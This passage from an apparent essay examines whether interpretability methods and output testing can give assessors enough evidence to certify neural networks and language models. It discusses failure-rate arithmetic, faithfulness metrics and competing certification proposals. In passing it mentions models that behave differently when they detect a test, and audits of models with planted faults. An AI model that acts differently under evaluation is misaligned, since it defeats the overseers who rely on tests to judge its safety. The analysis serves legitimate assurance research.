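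An explanation could be one source of that prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini considered a similar role for mathematical proofs, but a proof, like any analysis, leaves doubts about its method and assumptions. They also warned that adding a good track record to a long test increases an assessor's confidence, but not dramatically.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and said that their basic message still held. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but doubts then shift to the test equipment and to the program that decides whether each output is right. Comparing a network with a surrogate avoids the doubt about that program because it only checks whether two outputs match,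 but the simulated inputs still have to resemble those in service.

They also suggested treating evidence that a system has no faults as support for a "probability of perfection", separate from any failure rate. This is a sensible way to combine an explanation with tests. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that a proof of safety is flawed, and that a system with a flawed proof would fail on one demand in 1,000. The chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. The figure of 1 in 1,000 has to come from tests, because a flawed proof is compatible with any failure rate.

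The acceptable failure rate also depends on how widely people use the system. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a rate of one failure per billion hours would give a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years. If a chatbot answered a billion prompts a day and one answer in a million were hazardous, it would produce 1,000 hazardous answers daily. Testers could establish that rate with three million independent prompts, but the result would apply only to people who use the chatbot as the sample assumed, and not to attackers, who do not choose their prompts at random.

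### Conditions beyond accuracy

An accurate explanation is of little use to an assessor if it describes inputs or a version of the network other than those in service. The developer should declare the inputs before measuring anything, and show how the system will detect or exclude all others. Agogino and colleagues describe an operational design domain with parameters, which for an aircraft might be ranges of speed and altitude. Open-ended text has no comparable list of parameters. A developer can declare a narrow set of inputs, such as a fixed form with a few blanks, but this gives up most of what makes a language model useful.

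The assessor should also be able to reproduce the result, preferably with inputs the developer has not seen. That requires the weights, the code, the exact ablation method and the random seeds. The assessor also needs a record of failed attempts, because researchers often report carefully selected examples and leave out negative results, as Barez and colleagues observe.

Many of the results also depend on software that nobody checks by hand, such as verifiers, programs that search for circuits, and language models that label features. In aviation, engineers have to qualify such a tool by showing that it is dependable enough for the reliance they place on it. There is little data on dependability even for established tools. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Relying only on the program that checks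 a proof, as with compact proofs, can reduce the problem because only that program then needs qualifying.

Evidence about one version of a network does not automatically apply to the next. Agogino and colleagues treat a retrained network as a new model. They also ask for separate evidence about converting a trained model into the program that will run on the aircraft, so an explanation of the trained model may not hold for the converted one. In both cases, the uniform argument can reduce the new evidence needed. If the developer proves that the outputs of the old and new versions never differ by more than δ, and the old version had a safety margin above δ, then the new version is also safe.

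Finally, an assessor would need to see a record of the method's success in blind trials, like the audits of models with planted faults. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for development methods with a perfect record, which applies equally well here. After n successes in n trials, an assessor who began with no opinion should put the chance of success in the next trial at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and 98 give 99%. Even these figures hold only if the next network resembles the earlier ones.

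Standards bodies are beginning to decide which requirements will apply to AI software. A draft of the third edition of IEC 61508, published by the British standards body BSI, applies its general requirements unchanged to one class of AI software. For a second class, it adds requirements from a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-5 ED3*, voting on another part of the new edition closed on 13 November 2026.

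### Five dimensions for grading an explanation

Researchers measure interpretability methods in incompatible ways, so Barez and colleagues propose that every method should report on the same five dimensions:

- Attribution faithfulness is how well the importance a method assigns to each component matches the measured effect of intervening on it.
- Completeness is how much of the behaviour the identified components account for. One measure is the share of inputs on which ablating them has more than a chosen minimum effect.
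- Stability is whether the finding survives changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed, slightly different settings or a paraphrase.
- Causal validity is whether the components are necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it and specific to it.
- Human interpretability is whether the explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour or repair its errors.

Necessity and sufficiency are ratios. If the score measures performance on the behaviour,

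necessity = 1 − (score with the circuit ablated / normal score)

sufficiency = score with everything else ablated / normal score

The sufficiency and necessity ratios are most informative together. If a researcher has found only one of a model's two identical routes to an answer, that route has a sufficiency of 1 but a necessity of 0. An assessor can tell from this combination that the model has a backup and that disabling the circuit will not remove the behaviour. The three name-mover heads in GPT-2, which have such backups, would have had a necessity of only about 0.05.

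A researcher calculates a circuit's specificity by dividing its effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If ablating the circuit lowers the target score by 4 and three control scores by 2, 1 and 1, the specificity is 4/8, or 0.5. A developer who plans to disable a dangerous circuit needs this number to know what else would stop working.

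Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers define the scope first, choose baselines such as individual neurons or random directions, repeat the analysis with different settings, and report failures as well as successes. An assessor could adopt most of this procedure unchanged. The comparison with random components is especially useful because a high score means little if a random circuit of the same size scores nearly as well.

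The scores are less suitable for certification because nearly all are averages. An explanation could have 99% coverage and still miss the inputs that cause accidents. Barez and colleagues also concede that their thresholds may have no theoretical basis. When the claim concerns a failure limit, the two transfer arguments can supply thresholds by requiring either that the disagreement rate fit within the permitted failure rate or that δ be smaller than the margin. A claim of absence has no comparable threshold, and an assessor would need a limit on the worst case rather than a higher average.

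### Whether interpretability can underpin certification

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, argue that audits, certification and insurance need causal evidence about what happens inside a model, and that mechanistic interpretability can provide it. They want developers to design models for inspection, with sparse, separate modules and "audit hooks" that keep unalterable records of the circuits behind each decision. Certification bodies would repeat standard interventions on every new version to confirm that its circuits still behave the same way. Insurers could examine how robust the safety-critical circuits are.

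Repeating the interventions after retraining would help, and an outsider could check the results. But Sengupta and colleagues expect the evidence to support more than it can. In one of their examples, a regulator inspects a model's circuits to confirm that its decision rules comply with anti-discrimination norms. The regulator would have to show that no part of the model breaks those norms. A lending circuit might ignore ethnicity while another part of the model inferred it from the applicant's address. Likewise, finding that a known circuit is unchanged after an update does not rule out a new one. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that one behaviour may have several valid explanations, that the methods do not yet scale to frontier models, and that "explanation theater", a persuasive story that fails under scrutiny, could give auditors false confidence.

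Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, would base certification on outputs instead. Experts in each field would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real results, using standard protocols, review panels and audit trails. Users would rely on the experts, much as patients rely on a pharmacist. Afroogh and colleagues compare a system certified this way to acetaminophen, a painkiller that doctors have used for decades without fully understanding how it works.

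They criticize post-hoc explanations, which use a simpler model or a list of important inputs to account for a decision after it has been made. They cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI system with explanations lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them notice the bias. An explanation that merely sounds plausible could mislead an assessor in the same way.

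They also argue that surrogates are paradoxical. If a surrogate matches the network completely and faithfully, the network is not a black box and needs no surrogate. If it does not match, someone needs another model to explain how the two are related, then another to explain that one, and so on. Both halves of this argument fail. An assessor needs only a limit on how much the surrogate and the network differ, not an explanation of how they are related, and a test or a proof can provide that limit without a further model. An exact surrogate can itself make a network readable, as the list of rules from *NN2Rules* does for some small networks.

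Afroogh and colleagues argue that having experts check the explanations would produce "expert-endorsed misinformation" if the explanations were unfaithful. They are right about experts who only judge whether an explanation makes sense. But an assessor who repeats the ablations, tries new inputs and looks for counterexamples tests the explanation against the network, and can reject it.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) raises a related problem for people who want to contest a decision. LIME and SHAP are popular tools for estimating how much each input contributed to an output. Someone who challenges their results is challenging an approximation of the model, built by a different system with different logic. This is a good reason not to treat these results as the grounds for a decision, but they can still help investigators find faults. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*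 (2025) proposes a limited role of this kind in British healthcare, where developers would enter explanation results in the hazard log and use them as supporting evidence in the clinical safety case, alongside the existing requirements.

Checking outputs also has limits. Before release, a new model lacks acetaminophen's long record of use by very large numbers of people. Experts can review a diagnosis before a doctor acts on it, but they cannot review each command from a flight controller in time. Assessors need some form of analysis for failures too rare for any practical test to reveal.

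The two positions overlap. Sengupta and colleagues also distrust LIME and SHAP, and Afroogh and colleagues still want developers to study models' internals for debugging and safety evaluation. Where failures are common enough to measure and experts have time to check, verifying outputs takes less work and is more dependable than explaining the network. It is least adequate for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, because the experts would be certifying behaviour that might not continue after deployment. For such a model, evidence from the internals can reveal a problem that doesn't show in the outputs, but a developer who finds no problem still has to show that the search would have detected one.
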